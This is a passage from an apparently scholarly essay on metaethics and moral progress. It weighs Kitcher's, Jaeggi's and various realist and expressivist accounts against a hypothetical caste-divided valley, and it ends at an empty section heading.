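Allen Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, thinks Kitcher's theory does not justify this verdict, because Kitcher describes morality's function in two ways. Sometimes it is to remedy altruism failures because they cause trouble, and sometimes it is to remedy them whether or not they do. If the point is to avoid trouble, the schools are a success, and probably take fewer resources than sharing the harvest would. The elders have failed only if the point is to respond to other people's wishes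 for its own sake.

Buchanan suggests that Kitcher overlooks the difference because he assumes that early human bands were small and needed every adult's cooperation, so any adult could in effect veto a rule by threatening to withdraw. Where everyone has that power, the only way to avoid trouble is to take everyone's wishes into account. But most people have lived in unequal societies for thousands of years. The valley's upper caste has weapons, stores of grain and more labourers than it needs, so it can avoid trouble without considering everyone's wishes. Buchanan also doubts that early bands were as equal as Kitcher supposes. Men dominate women in many of the small-scale societies that anthropologists have described, and a poor hunter probably needed the band more than it needed him.

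This leaves Kitcher with a dilemma. If morality began as a way to avoid trouble, he has explained it from a non-moral starting point, as he hoped to, but not why its function today should be to respond to everyone's wishes. If people were trying from the beginning to respond to everyone's wishes for their own sake, they already had a moral commitment, and he has not explained where it came from.

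Buchanan mentions two ways to fill the gap. People may have learned to reason about their norms and come to see that others matter even when they pose no threat, or societies that took everybody's wishes seriously may have outlasted those that did not. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) reads Kitcher as offering a third, in which people invented morality because living with one another's limited altruism was unpleasant, and then came to value altruism as part of that practice. Similarly, someone who takes up chess to pass the time may come to care about playing well. All three explanations are plausible as history. But the people in the valley have also come to value patience for its own sake, and nothing in this kind of explanation shows that patience is the wrong value.

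Kitcher's more demanding description of the function also requires less than it seems to, because a rule can acknowledge everybody's wishes without giving them equal weight. The elders might say that they have considered the lower caste's wishes and count them a tenth as much as their own. Buchanan thinks that questions about moral standing have to come first, because the answers determine whose wishes count at all. Epicurus and Hobbes, as he reads them, held versions of an old view that people have moral standing only because they can help or harm others. Many people think that one of the great advances in morality was replacing this view with the idea that everyone has rights simply as a human being. Buchanan cannot see how a theory that starts from equal threats could explain that change.

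### Equality as far as cooperation requires it

Kitcher defines moral truth by progress, and progress by function. Michael Smith argues in *Function and Truth in Ethics* that if the function is to keep people cooperating, then "Women are the equals of men" is false. It would be true only that women are the equals of men to the extent that treating them otherwise would interfere with cooperation. "It is good to relieve pain, wherever it occurs" would also be false, since people ignore vast amounts of human and animal pain without cooperating any less. In the valley, the corresponding truth would be that the lower caste deserves whatever it takes to prevent riots, which is very little after two generations of schooling.

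Smith adds a more cynical possibility, in which men have more power than women but not enough to keep women's cooperation without some compromise. If everybody comes to believe that the sexes are equal, women may press less hard for change because they trust men to make the changes willingly. The belief would then help people cooperate while leaving men with most of their power, and on Kitcher's definition it would be false. Smith thinks this is more or less what has happened.

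Kitcher could answer that Smith has picked the wrong function, and that progressive rules must respond to everyone's wishes even when cooperation doesn't depend on doing so. Equality would then be easier to defend, but Kitcher would face Buchanan's dilemma again.

Amia Srinivasan, whom Smith quotes, thinks Kitcher treats a request for justification as a request for a causal explanation. Kitcher says women's rights spread partly because people learned what women wanted and because traditionalists eventually wanted a quieter life. This may explain why people came to believe in equal rights, but it does not show that the belief was justified.

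Someone who accepts Kitcher's history can look elsewhere for the justification, and Smith describes two options. One is expressivism, on which a reformer in the valley who says that the castes are equal may be endorsing a norm of equal treatment and condemning the rules she grew up with. She can do this even if she expects reform to bring back the riots, because she may think that a turbulent future with equality would be better than a peaceful one without it.

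The other, which Smith prefers, is an argument in the tradition of Kant. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The function of an agent is to realise its desires.
2. An ideal agent would therefore be good at finding out what the world is like and good at getting what it wants.
3. These abilities can conflict, for instance when someone wants to believe a thing whether or not it is true. To resolve such conflicts, an ideal agent needs an overriding desire not to interfere with its own use of these abilities, now or later, and a desire to help preserve them.
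4. It cannot consistently limit these desires to itself, so it wants to help every agent and to interfere with none.
5. What a person has reason to do depends on what that person's ideal counterpart would want.

If all this is correct, the elders have a strong reason to close their schools, which prevent children from finding out what the world is like. The fourth step is probably the hardest to accept, and Smith defends it in other work. The argument also starts from a function, though of agents rather than moral rules, so anyone who doubts that a function can show what people ought to do may doubt this argument too.

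### Why a function does not settle what people ought to do

David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Kitcher's proposed explanation is that once people regard morality as a technology, facts about how to make it work better can justify changing it.

O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues agree in *Deus Ex Machina* that progress is easy to define this way as long as morality has one function, or several that do not conflict. In the valley they do conflict, because peace has deprived half the people of what they could have made of their lives. Kitcher then has to say which function matters more. He favours the original one, remedying altruism failures, arguing that this choice fits well with his other commitments and continues a project humans have been engaged in all along.

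O'Connor and colleagues reply that coherence and continuity pick out Kitcher's values without justifying them. Many harsh and simple codes are coherent. The elders' teaching about birth, patience and the next life is fairly coherent too, and in a few centuries it will also have continuity. People admire the abolition of slavery because it agrees with the values they hold most dearly, not because it made morality more coherent or kept it closer to its past. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that people have to defend those values with ordinary moral reasons, such as the effect of the schools on the children who attend them. A critic can accuse the elders of cruelty or unfairness, but not of misunderstanding what morality is for.

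Sager (2014), in *Normative Ethics after Pragmatic Naturalism*, also thinks that Kitcher's moral recommendations do not fit his account of how morality developed. Sager proposes that pragmatists use empirical research on participatory democracy to find ways to handle deep moral conflicts. Kitcher has since moved somewhat towards democracy, but he describes an ideal conversation rather than studying real assemblies.

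### Kitcher's later answer

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher turns from the function of morality to the way people should conduct moral inquiry. He calls his method democratic contractualism. Kellogg lists its eleven principles, from which the main steps are these:

1. Somebody resents a situation that the accepted morality permits. This is enough to make the situation a candidate for inquiry.
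2. The group decides which complaints are urgent. A complaint qualifies if well-informed representatives of every perspective in the group, who start out sympathetic to the people complaining, would endorse it as urgent.
3. People discuss the situation in a way that comes as close as possible to an ideal conversation. Such a conversation represents everyone with a stake in the outcome, excludes proposals and arguments that conflict with the best available information, and requires participants to engage with one another's perspectives.
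4. A proposed change is justified if an ideal conversation would endorse it.
5. If somebody argues that the people complaining do not deserve a sympathetic hearing, because of what is supposedly suitable for people like them, the group investigates that claim separately.
6. Even when nobody complains, the group periodically reviews its restrictions on the kinds of life that different people may aspire to.

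Suppose only upper-caste children may learn to read, and a gravedigger who wants her daughter to learn resents this. Her resentment is enough reason to inquire into the rule. The elders will say that a gravedigger has no business with such ambitions, and the fifth step requires the group to examine that claim. The elders may add that her people are incapable of reading. But their only evidence is that none of her people can read, and that is because nobody has taught them. The best available information would not support the claim that they are incapable, or presumably the doctrine about earlier lives. A conversation on these terms seems very unlikely to leave the rule in place.

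Kellogg quotes one of the commentators in Kitcher's book, who objects that oppressed people have mostly made progress by seizing power, not by conversation. The elders have no reason to invite the gravedigger to talk. But Kitcher's test is whether an ideal conversation *would* endorse a change. If the lower caste won the right to read by refusing to dig graves, this could still be progress by his standard. A more serious weakness is that nobody can hold the ideal conversation, so people have to guess how it would end, using the values they already have.

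If the schools succeed completely, no gravedigger is resentful. Kitcher calls such cases "false consciousness", and his main example is the traditional role of women. In the extreme form, everybody agrees that certain kinds of life are unsuitable for a group, including the members who could have lived them well, so nobody complains. The sixth step, meant for these cases, is to estimate how much suffering and confinement the restrictions would be causing if they turned out to have no justification.

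It is less clear why people would have a duty to carry out this review. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* considers Kitcher's method as a "pure" procedure in Rawls's sense, meaning that an outcome is right only because the procedure produced it, as in a fair lottery. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure, because the defendant is guilty or innocent whatever the jury decides. If moral progress is whatever the right kind of conversation produces, there is no independent fact that the valley has gone wrong, and the conversation never starts if nobody complains.

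Pointing out that the lower caste got its beliefs from its rulers does not help much, because it does not show how those beliefs would fare in an ideal conversation. A realist could say that such schools are unlikely to teach the moral truth, but someone who denies that there is any moral truth apart from the procedure cannot. Better information would expose the false claim about reading, but people in the lower caste might know all the facts and still prefer their station. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* concludes that Kitcher must either accept that nobody has a duty to change anything in that case, or appeal to a moral standard from outside the procedure. It favours the first option, partly because people almost always find out that something is morally wrong by being told.

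This seems to underrate the value of a review. Cities inspect bridges without waiting for evidence that a particular one is unsafe, and people who know that earlier societies silenced their victims have some reason to check whether they are doing the same. But bridge inspectors know what an unsafe bridge is. The people reviewing the valley's rules need some idea of what an unjustified restriction is, and they cannot get it from the fact that nobody has complained.

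### Do the conditions assume equality?

The elders could also reject the conversation itself. Kitcher wants it to represent everyone affected and, according to *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, wants the participants to regard one another with sympathy and as equals. An elder who believes gravediggers should have no say in how the valley is run will think these conditions decide the question in advance.

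The elder is partly right. Kitcher has built in the claim that the lower caste's perspective counts, which the elder denies. But he has not built in every conclusion that a liberal would like, because people who treat one another as equals in the conversation could still agree to unequal results, such as that surgeons should earn more than porters, or that a few experienced people should settle boundary disputes.

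Kitcher defends the conditions by saying that he learned them from history. He thinks that in the clearest cases of moral progress people were imperfectly approaching a conversation of this kind, and that we can see the pattern if we "focus only on the heroes". But the history supports equality only for people who already use equality to judge it, because the choice of heroes depends on the historian's values. A historian who shared the elders' values would choose the founders of the schools, and would conclude from their example that wise men should decide and everyone else should listen.

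This does not make the conditions wrong. Lenman openly treats the demand that inquirers answer to one another as a moral commitment. Kitcher could do the same, but he would then have to give up the idea that a procedure can make a change progressive without a prior moral judgement.

### Progress as learning

Rahel Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, summarises a theory that is supposed to work without such help. She sets it out in *Progress and Regression*, published in German in 2023 and in English in 2025. She works in the Frankfurt School tradition of critical theory, and Ebner-Landy, in *Norm Smuggling*, suggests reading the book as a synthesis of Western Marxism, pragmatism and psychoanalysis. Her theory is about how societies change, and she does not present it as a position in metaethics. But she also holds that people understand what is good by understanding what progress is, not the other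 way round, so she faces the same question as Kitcher.

For Jaeggi, progress depends on how a society changes, not on where it ends up. She says that if she woke up able to fly, it would be strange to call this progress in her flying, because she would hardly have learned anything. A society progresses when it responds to its crises by learning in a way that builds on earlier experience, and regresses when something blocks that learning.

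Jaeggi also distinguishes a problem from a failure in how a society handles its problems. When the rains fail and people in a farming society starve, the famine is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no granaries, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from responding sensibly. Jaeggi thinks progress and regression occur only at this second level. She therefore looks at whether people "have learned to learn", and not just at whether a broken arrangement works again, since a society could achieve that by regressive means.

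This handles the valley case better than Kitcher's original theory did. Complaints are one of the main ways a society finds out what is going wrong, and the elders have taught half the population not to complain. Suppose the people who clear the drains notice that the wells are becoming foul. If they have learned to keep such thoughts to themselves, the upper caste will find out only when its children fall ill. The schools ended the riots by damaging the valley's ability to notice problems, which is close to what Jaeggi means by regression.

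But the elders could fix this fault by asking the drain-clearers for a weekly report on the wells, rewarding accurate reports, and revising the lessons whenever discontent began to show. The valley's people would then be good at learning, including learning how to keep a caste content.

### Can any change count as learning?

Hanno Sauer similarly argues in *Trust the Process* that getting better at solving problems is not sufficient for moral progress. The officials at the Wannsee Conference of 1942 used what they had learned from experience to solve what they saw as the problem of how to murder millions of people. Sauer thinks that getting better at solving problems is not necessary for moral progress either. When a country bans thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, or allows gay couples to marry, things get better even if nobody has become better at solving problems.

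Jaeggi counts Europe's turn to fascism as a regression. She could reply that the Nazis had cut themselves off from any experience that might have shown them how badly they misunderstood their situation. They surely had, but this reply makes the verdict depend on how badly they reasoned, and their murders would have been no better if they had reasoned well.

Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, asks how to tell learning from a mere change of mind. Someone who learns biology comes to believe what biologists have good evidence for, so "learning" normally implies a standard for getting things right. Supporters of Donald Trump might say experience has taught them that mass immigration was a mistake. Fuerstein thinks this is unlearning, but he thinks so because he believes they are wrong about the facts and the morality of immigration. Getting the facts right may not be enough.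 Jaeggi argues that people who defend traditional gender roles as natural are refusing to face reality, but Fuerstein points out that someone could accept that the roles are not natural and still think it better to live by them.

Maya Krishnan, who reviewed the book for *Boston Review* in 2025, imagines a "Tradwife Society" that develops gradually. Activists win financial incentives for women who stay at home, and then school lessons that glorify devoted wives and mothers. As more people come to share the activists' view of what counts as a problem, they support more such measures. Although this may look like brainwashing, progressives also want schools to teach that slavery is beyond debate and that "no means no", and they call the result learning. Krishnan argues that words such as "learning" and "problem-solving" can describe almost any social change if they contain no idea of what is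 good for people. A conservative might add that people learn more deeply in a religious community with few choices than in a liberal society with many, and it is hard to see how Jaeggi could disagree without some view of the good.

Krishnan also recognizes a strength of Jaeggi's view. On that view, the ideal of sexual autonomy became thinkable only after material changes such as birth control and women's entry into paid work, so it is misleading to treat it as a timeless standard that people were slow to notice. This is a good reason to study where moral standards come from, but we still need a standard to judge whether the change was for the better.

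### Three standards and what they cost

The valley can help to compare the available standards if we vary the reason why its lower caste keeps quiet.

| Why nobody complains | Functional standard: social peace | Procedural standard: an ideal conversation | Substantive standard: equal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are afraid | Solved, though guards are expensive | Not solved, because they would object if it were safe | Not solved |
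| They believe falsehoods about themselves | Solved | Probably not solved, if the conversation takes place | Not solved |
| They know the facts and prefer their station | Solved | Solved | Not solved |

An advantage of the functional standard is that whether a rule meets it is a factual question, and the elders and their critics could agree on the answer. The drawback is that the valley meets the standard in all three cases. Defenders of the standard can replace social peace with a more attractive function, such as responding to everyone's needs, but like the functional realists, they would then need a moral argument for choosing it.

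A purely procedural standard allows different societies to reach different answers and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer beforehand. But its defenders have to accept whatever the procedure produces, including the caste order if well-informed people endorse it. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* suggests that this might be more palatable if we treat morality as a joint project, in which people create moral facts by accepting them together, as they do with facts about money and marriage. In the valley, this might mean that gravediggers really do owe their service to the upper caste because everyone accepts that they do.

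That may be less absurd than it sounds. A nun who vows obedience also knowingly accepts a low station, and few people think anyone should rescue her. But she made her vow as an adult and could have lived differently, while the gravediggers' children are born into their station. To explain why this difference matters, a proceduralist would have to make a substantive moral claim about what people owe to children.

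The remaining option is to state a standard and defend it as a moral one. Sauer recommends this, and accuses Jaeggi of relying on moral convictions that she will not spell out. Fuerstein finds such a standard in Dewey. On this view, a society makes progress when it increases "deep satisfaction", meaning people's contentment with their social order after reflecting on it with good information and sympathy for one another. Everyone's satisfaction matters equally, and different societies can increase it in different ways. Good procedures are important because they tend to produce lasting satisfaction, but they do not themselves constitute progress.

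Even by this standard, we cannot clearly condemn the valley if the lower caste is well informed and content. Fuerstein predicts that strongly hierarchical beliefs would not survive when people engage with one another as equals and have decent information. Sauer similarly doubts claims that whole societies once accepted practices such as slavery, since those who make them tend to forget about the slaves. Both may be right that the last row of the table describes no real society. But if it did, an egalitarian who still condemned the caste order would have to tell well-informed people that they were mistaken about their own lives. That is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks, as liberals usually do, that people's considered judgements about their own lives deserve respect.

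A substantive standard also allows people to rank societies, which is what Jaeggi most wants to avoid. Europeans once justified colonial rule by treating other peoples as backward versions of themselves. Fuerstein admits that his standard will tend to favour Western countries on issues such as gender equality. In the United Nations index he cites, only one of the top ten countries and four of the top twenty are outside the West. He calls this "weak hegemony", meaning a claim to be ahead without the violence and theft that used to go with it. Sauer is less troubled, because he thinks that being ahead doesn't justify invasion. Adults read better than seven-year-olds, he says, but nobody concludes that they should invade the schools. He also thinks that Jaeggi's theory would rank societies anyway, because some would turn out to have learned less than others. This seems right, although in practice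 it has been harder to keep such judgements separate from invasion than it is in theory.

The last problem with an open moral standard is that its defenders may have nothing to say that the elders are bound to accept. A realist would add that the elders are missing a fact. O'Connor and colleagues think people can do without this addition, and can recognise that equality is merely one of their values without caring about it any less. On balance this seems the best of the three options for an anti-realist, and it keeps what is useful in the others. People who openly start from equality can still use discussion as evidence of who is being wronged, much as a court uses a trial, and they can still ask whether a reform works. But they may also wonder whether they are wrong about equality, or about what it requires, and an anti-realist has to explain what they are wondering about.

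## Can inquirers doubt, err and learn without independent facts?

Suppose a reformer in the valley has argued for years that the castes are equal, and one night she wonders whether she has been wrong. A realist can easily explain her doubt by saying that there is a fact about the standing of the two castes and she is asking whether her belief matches it. Some realists go further and argue that anyone who seriously asks a moral question already relies on such facts.

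### Brink on where people start

David Brink makes the modest version of this argument in *Moral realism and the foundations of ethics*, first published in 1989. He thinks people begin as realists about ethics without noticing it. They make moral claims that can be true or false, they regard some people as more perceptive than others, and they think that moral views have improved over time, as with slavery. They become anti-realists, if they ever do, because they decide that realism has commitments they can't defend. His case then goes roughly like this:

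1. People conduct moral inquiry as if there were correct answers that they could miss.
2. If there are moral facts that do not depend on their beliefs, this is a sensible way to behave.
3. People should therefore remain realists unless they meet objections strong enough to dislodge them.
4. The usual objections are not strong enough, because moral facts are no stranger than many facts that scientists accept, and no harder to know.

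*A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism* (Yasenchuk, 1995) explains the fourth step. On Brink's view, natural and social facts make up moral facts somewhat as molecules make up water, and people can test a moral principle indirectly by combining it with other assumptions and seeing what follows. For example, someone who thinks that injustice breeds resentment, and that leaving all the care to daughters is unjust, can predict that the sister will resent it. Yasenchuk argues that moral principles can't be tested this way. An anti-realist can also object that we can predict the sister's resentment just as easily from what she wants and what her brothers expect of her.

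The third step gives realism a smaller advantage than it seems to. Brink himself, in the chapter *Moral Realism and Moral Inquiry* (1989), requires a realist to believe in objective moral facts. The behaviour in the first step shows that people distinguish better answers from worse ones, but not that they think the difference is independent of every human point of view. Most of them have probably never considered the question. Realism may deserve an initial presumption in its favour, but anti-realists can overcome it by explaining the same behaviour.

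### Enoch on deliberation

David Enoch thinks that nobody can deliberate sincerely without relying on independent facts. His main example is someone deciding between a career in law and one in philosophy. When people deliberate, they try to make the *right* choice, and it feels as though that choice is already there to find. When they pick one of several identical cereal boxes, any box will do. In the abstract of *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, Enoch describes these truths as ones that successful inquirers discover rather than create.

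Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, sets out the argument in steps, which in plainer words are these:

1. If people cannot rationally opt out of a project, and the project would lose its point without a certain way of forming beliefs, then they may rely on that way of forming beliefs without first justifying it.
2. People cannot rationally opt out of deliberating about what to do.
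3. Deliberation would lose its point if people did not believe the things it commits them to.
4. One of those things is that there are facts about what people ought to do, which do not depend on anyone's psychology and do not reduce to facts of other kinds.
5. People therefore have some justification for believing in such facts, though other evidence might outweigh it.

Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett object to the first step. They argue that whatever justifies a belief must have some positive connection with its truth, and that a belief could be indispensable to a project and still be false. A climber who has lost the path may need to believe that he will survive in order to keep walking, but his need is not evidence that he will.

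Kelley accepts the objection and tries to repair the argument. She limits the first step to projects that are part of being a successful inquirer, someone whose inquiries reach the truth often enough. Deliberation is one such project. To find out where to buy lion's mane mushrooms, for example, you have to decide how to get to the farmers' market and what to do if an accident blocks the road. If such decisions are part of seeking the truth, then the beliefs they require have the missing connection with truth.

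This makes the first step more plausible, but not the fourth. Deciding how to get round an accident doesn't obviously require any view about independent normative facts. People may also be unable to deliberate without assuming they are free to choose, but that hardly proves they are free.

In *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, Lenman (2014) concentrates on this weakness. Enoch acknowledges that the less he builds into the idea of deliberation, the more plausible it is that nobody can give it up, but the less plausible it is that it requires independent facts. Lenman thinks no version of the idea makes both claims plausible. He invents the word "schmeliberation" for practical thinking whose standards come entirely from what people deeply care about, such as love, security, justice and country air. Someone can do this well or badly. A person who chooses a career badly may end up poor and miserable,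 whether or not independent facts exist. Lenman also thinks that schmeliberating feels exactly like deliberating, and not like arbitrarily picking a cereal box.

Enoch answers that people who deliberate know their desires are *merely* their desires, so relying on them would be arbitrary. Lenman replies by comparing two men who turn on a radio. One, from an example by Warren Quinn, has a brute urge to turn on radios and no further reason. The other, Albert, wants to hear Bach's Mass in B minor. He loves the piece, nobody else needs him for the next hour, and he thinks music like this belongs in a good life. Albert can criticise any one of his desires in light of thousands of others. He might have had a quite different set of desires, but Lenman does not see why this should stop him from using the ones he has.

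Lenman's argument is convincing about careers and radios. The reformer's case is harder, because she is asking whether equality matters as much as she has always thought, and she already knows how much she cares about it. If she is told what follows from her concerns, she may think this answers a different question. To handle her case, anti-realists have to explain moral doubt in more detail.

### Confidence and importance

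Michael Smith argued in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) that expressivists cannot explain even everyday moral doubt. Moral judgements vary in certitude (how confident the person is), importance (how much they think is at stake) and robustness (how well their confidence survives new information). But a desire seems to vary only in its strength and in how long that strength lasts. If robustness corresponds to how long the strength lasts, then strength has to represent both certitude and importance. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, illustrates the difference between these two with a person who is equally sure that lying is wrong and that torturing an innocent person is wrong, but who thinks torture is much worse.

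Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. The elder brother is 95% sure that he ought to admit to his mother that he forgot to ring her, and he rates the importance of this at 2 out of 10. He is only 19% sure that selling her house without asking would wrong her, but if it would, he rates the importance at 10. Suppose his motivation in each case is his confidence multiplied by the importance, which gives 1.9 for both. If his judgements were simply desires, they would be equally strong and nothing would distinguish them. Yet he has a good reason to find out more about the house and very little reason to keep thinking about the phone call.

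An expressivist might say that judging something valuable is wanting to want it, and that confidence is the strength of the outer desire and importance the strength of the inner one. Smith replies that the reverse assignment would be just as natural. He adds that the person actually has only the outer desire, so the stronger outer desire would always win. But a slight suspicion that something is terribly wrong sometimes outweighs near certainty about something minor, though not always.

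The best expressivist answer appeared twice in January 2003, in Lenman's *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* and Ridge's *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*. Both papers add a belief to the desire. The elder brother wants to do what a better version of himself, perhaps wiser and better informed, would advise, and he has beliefs about what that adviser would say. His confidence that selling the house would be wrong is his confidence that the adviser would oppose it. The importance he gives the matter is how strongly he thinks the adviser would feel about it. He can therefore think his better self is unlikely to object, but expect any objection to be fierce. Lenman is quite sure that an improved Lenman would want him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether the same adviser thinks it is high time he got married.

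On this account, the speaker's attitudes determine who counts as an ideal adviser, not the meaning of "wrong". This distinguishes it from the realist theories about ideal advisers that it may resemble. Ridge mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect who, according to Richard Holton, considered reason and knowledge deeply harmful. They would have taken their fully informed selves for something like Satan. Someone else may want an adviser who is altruistic, or who obeys God. These people disagree about whom to listen to, but Ridge thinks none of them need be confused about what moral words mean.

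The account is less helpful if the brother doubts the adviser. Perhaps knowing everything would make him cynical, and a cynic would be a poor guide to what he owes his mother. Ridge replies that this leaves only a narrow range of cases, and questions whether it makes sense to speak of confidence in a whole conception of the good. Lenman leaves more room for doubt. A religious believer might trust both her fully informed self and the self who obeys God, but be unsure whether they would agree. She might suspect that the better-informed self would stop valuing information so highly. On this view, she can question any of her standards by relying on her other standards.

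Another expressivist, Makins, replies that desires already have enough structure, because people can be ambivalent. In Plato's story, Leontius longs to look at some corpses but is disgusted by the idea, which is different from not caring either way. Psychologists can distinguish such conflict from indifference by measuring people's positive and negative attitudes separately, as K. J. Kaplan proposed in 1972. Makins suggests that moral doubt is this kind of conflict. That describes some doubts well, but the sister could be badly torn about moving her mother to a care home and still have no doubt that it was right.

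Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any version of non-cognitivism that has a chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem, which is to explain how moral words work in logical arguments, can also solve Smith's problem. If so, uncertainty is not an additional problem for expressivists. Constructivists can explain uncertainty more easily, by saying that the brother is unsure what follows from his own values or from the right procedure.

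### Could one's most stable views be mistaken?

Simon Blackburn had already used the idea of improvement to explain moral error. On his account, someone who says "I might be wrong about this" is worrying that some improvement in her outlook would lead her to abandon the view. She might become better informed, more imaginative or more sensitive to other people. This account covers most of the mistakes people actually worry about.

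Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, looks for a case that it does not cover. Suppose the reformer and an elder of the valley have learned all the relevant facts and heard everybody out. They still disagree about caste, and no change that either of them would regard as an improvement would bring them together. Egan calls a disagreement like this fundamental. His argument, applied to the reformer, runs as follows:

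1. On the quasi-realist's account, for her to think that one of her beliefs might be mistaken is to think that some change she would count as an improvement might lead her to give it up.
2. If the belief is stable, no such change would do this.
3. She therefore can't make sense of the idea that one of her beliefs is stable and also mistaken.
4. She *can* make sense of the idea that the elder's belief is stable by his standards and also mistaken, because all she has to do is reject it.
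5. So she has to think that other people can be fundamentally mistaken about morality and that she cannot.

This is embarrassing for Blackburn, who himself says it would be "unpardonably smug" to think oneself immune to error in a way that others are not.

The reformer can be humble up to a point, because she never knows which of her beliefs are stable. Somebody might tell her something tomorrow that changes her mind. But she and the elder are still not on equal terms, because she has a guarantee that *if* one of her beliefs is stable, it is true, and she gives him no such guarantee.

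Blackburn replies that Egan has confused two claims. The first is that a view is true if no improvement would undermine it. The second is that a view is true if nothing *the speaker would recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepts only the first, which treats everyone alike. The reformer can then admit that she might fail to recognise some improvements.

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, doubts that this is quite enough. Suppose the reformer rejects the elder's view, and so does everyone whose judgement she admires or could come to admire. It is then hard to say what she would be thinking if she thought he might still be right. When she calls a change an improvement, she expresses her own standards, and by hypothesis none of them favours the elder. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) also finds it unclear whether Blackburn's strategy extends to such cases.

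Quasi-realists could try to give the thought more content by making moral truth more independent of anyone's outlook. They already accept that cruelty would be wrong even if they approved of it, though Erdur notes that Blackburn understands this as a moral claim, not a metaphysical one. But Sharon Street argued in 2011 that if moral truth is so independent that everybody's best judgement could miss it, quasi-realists face the same evolutionary dilemma she had posed for realists.

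Allan Gibbard answered Street by distinguishing two kinds of realism that an expressivist might imitate. Vast realism treats our judgements as signs of separate facts, as smoke is a sign of fire, so we can ask how reliable they are. Tempered realism includes standards for when to trust a moral judgement but doesn't treat judgements fully as signs of anything separate. Gibbard recommends imitating only tempered realism. This seems the right choice for an expressivist, but it means giving up the idea that everyone's best judgement could fail to detect the moral truth.

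Lenman accepts this and tries to show that it is not smug. He describes smugness as a vice in people who have to talk to one another. The opposite vice is being so unsure of oneself that anybody can talk one out of anything, and the virtue lies somewhere between the two. Moral conversation depends on reciprocity, so the reformer should not ask the elder to be more willing to change his mind than she is to change hers. Lenman thinks nobody can fairly call her smug if she keeps to this. He also expects that disagreements between human beings are seldom fundamental. Even bitter opponents share a great deal, and since nobody is fully informed or perfectly rational, it is rash to conclude that further talk would be useless.

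He admits that truly fundamental disagreement is possible, and imagines clever aliens, the Others, whose moral beliefs are strange and perhaps rather horrible. He says the Others are "not really" wrong, "just very different." We might be appalled by what they do, as we are by earthquakes, but he sees no point in moral criticism because nobody is trying to share a community with them.

Many readers will find this hard to accept. If the Others tortured their young for amusement, most of us would think they were doing wrong, even if we could never speak to them. Lenman could say so too, since as a quasi-realist he thinks torture is wrong whatever the torturers believe. He declines because he thinks the remark would serve no purpose, but a moral judgement can be correct without being useful.

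Lenman's defence against the charge of smugness also answers a slightly different question from Egan's. Egan asked what the reformer could *mean* by the thought that she is fundamentally mistaken, while Lenman explains how she should treat the elder. She might treat him with perfect reciprocity and still be unable to say what that thought means.

Egan seems to have found something that quasi-realists cannot fully reproduce, though they may not lose much. A realist reformer can think, "Perhaps my best-considered view is false, and nothing I would ever accept as a reason could show me." That thought makes sense on her theory, but she can't act on it, because by definition no argument or experience she would respect could reveal the error. An expressivist can also do everything useful that the realist could do about her doubts, such as talking to gravediggers or checking what the elders say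 about history.

### Trial by combat

Realists can simply say that some ways of settling moral questions are better than others because they are more likely to lead to the truth. Imre Lakatos complained that Thomas Kuhn's account of science made it a matter of "mob psychology", and Lenman thinks that people may suspect the same of moral inquiry if it tracks no independent truth. People have believed that their neighbours were witches because everyone else did, and others have believed whatever would make them popular or whatever Stalin had announced. An anti-realist should be able to say what is wrong with forming beliefs in these ways.

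Lenman's test case is trial by combat. You say that I have wronged you, I deny it, and we fight until one of us gives up or dies. If the question is whether I took money from your wallet, anyone can explain why fighting is a stupid way to answer it. There is a fact about whether I took the money, and it has nothing to do with who fights better. But suppose we agree that I have made you my slave and disagree only about whether that wrongs you. Fighting still seems a stupid way to decide, but an expressivist can't begin explaining why by saying that it fails to track the moral truth.

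Lenman answers that good inquiry pays attention to the right things, while the result of a fight does not depend on them. In his example, thirteen-year-old Ian bullies a smaller boy, Mark. Ian notices whether Mark's reactions are funny but hardly notices how Mark feels. By fifteen he has realised that Mark was extremely distressed, and thinks that, compared with this, it does not matter at all whether anybody laughed. Similarly, a slave-owner may disregard what slavery does to a man's welfare and freedom because of the man's race. If someone gets him to see that race could never justify this, he starts to attend to things he had dismissed.

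Valerie Tiberius asked a similar question about open-mindedness in a 2012 paper. According to Alsharif (2020) in *Moral contingency and open-mindedness*, most philosophers value open-mindedness because it helps people reach the moral truth, so it is unclear why open-mindedness should matter if moral truths are not "out there". The first part of Tiberius's answer, as Lenman reports it, is that moral questions are thoroughly mixed up with factual ones. When the elder brother listens to his sister, he learns how often their mother wakes at night and how this affects his sister's work. He could be wrong about both, and would probably stay wrong if he refused to listen.

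Tiberius wants to defend open-mindedness about basic values as well. She had argued earlier that people also have to *appreciate* facts, by deciding which are relevant and how much they count. Their standards for doing this well, such as empathy, imagination and courage, may come from the kind of person they want to be rather than from a record of producing true beliefs. The brother may admire people who can hear an unwelcome complaint without getting defensive, and try to become one. If the siblings also want an arrangement that each of them can go on accepting, the goal Lenman gives moral inquiry, they have a further reason to listen. A brother who agrees only because the other two have worn him down will probably stop cooperating when they stop pressing him.

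*Scepticism about Intuition* (Lenman 2015) gives another example of this kind of instability, from the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. Sir Humphrey shows his colleague Bernard how to get any result from an opinion poll. Bernard favours bringing back national service after questions about teenage crime and lack of discipline, but opposes it after questions about the danger of war and giving guns to the young. Lenman remarks that Sir Humphrey has given Bernard quite a good philosophy tutorial. Bernard has learned that he has no settled view, and he could learn this without anybody knowing the moral truth about national service.

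### Is this circular?

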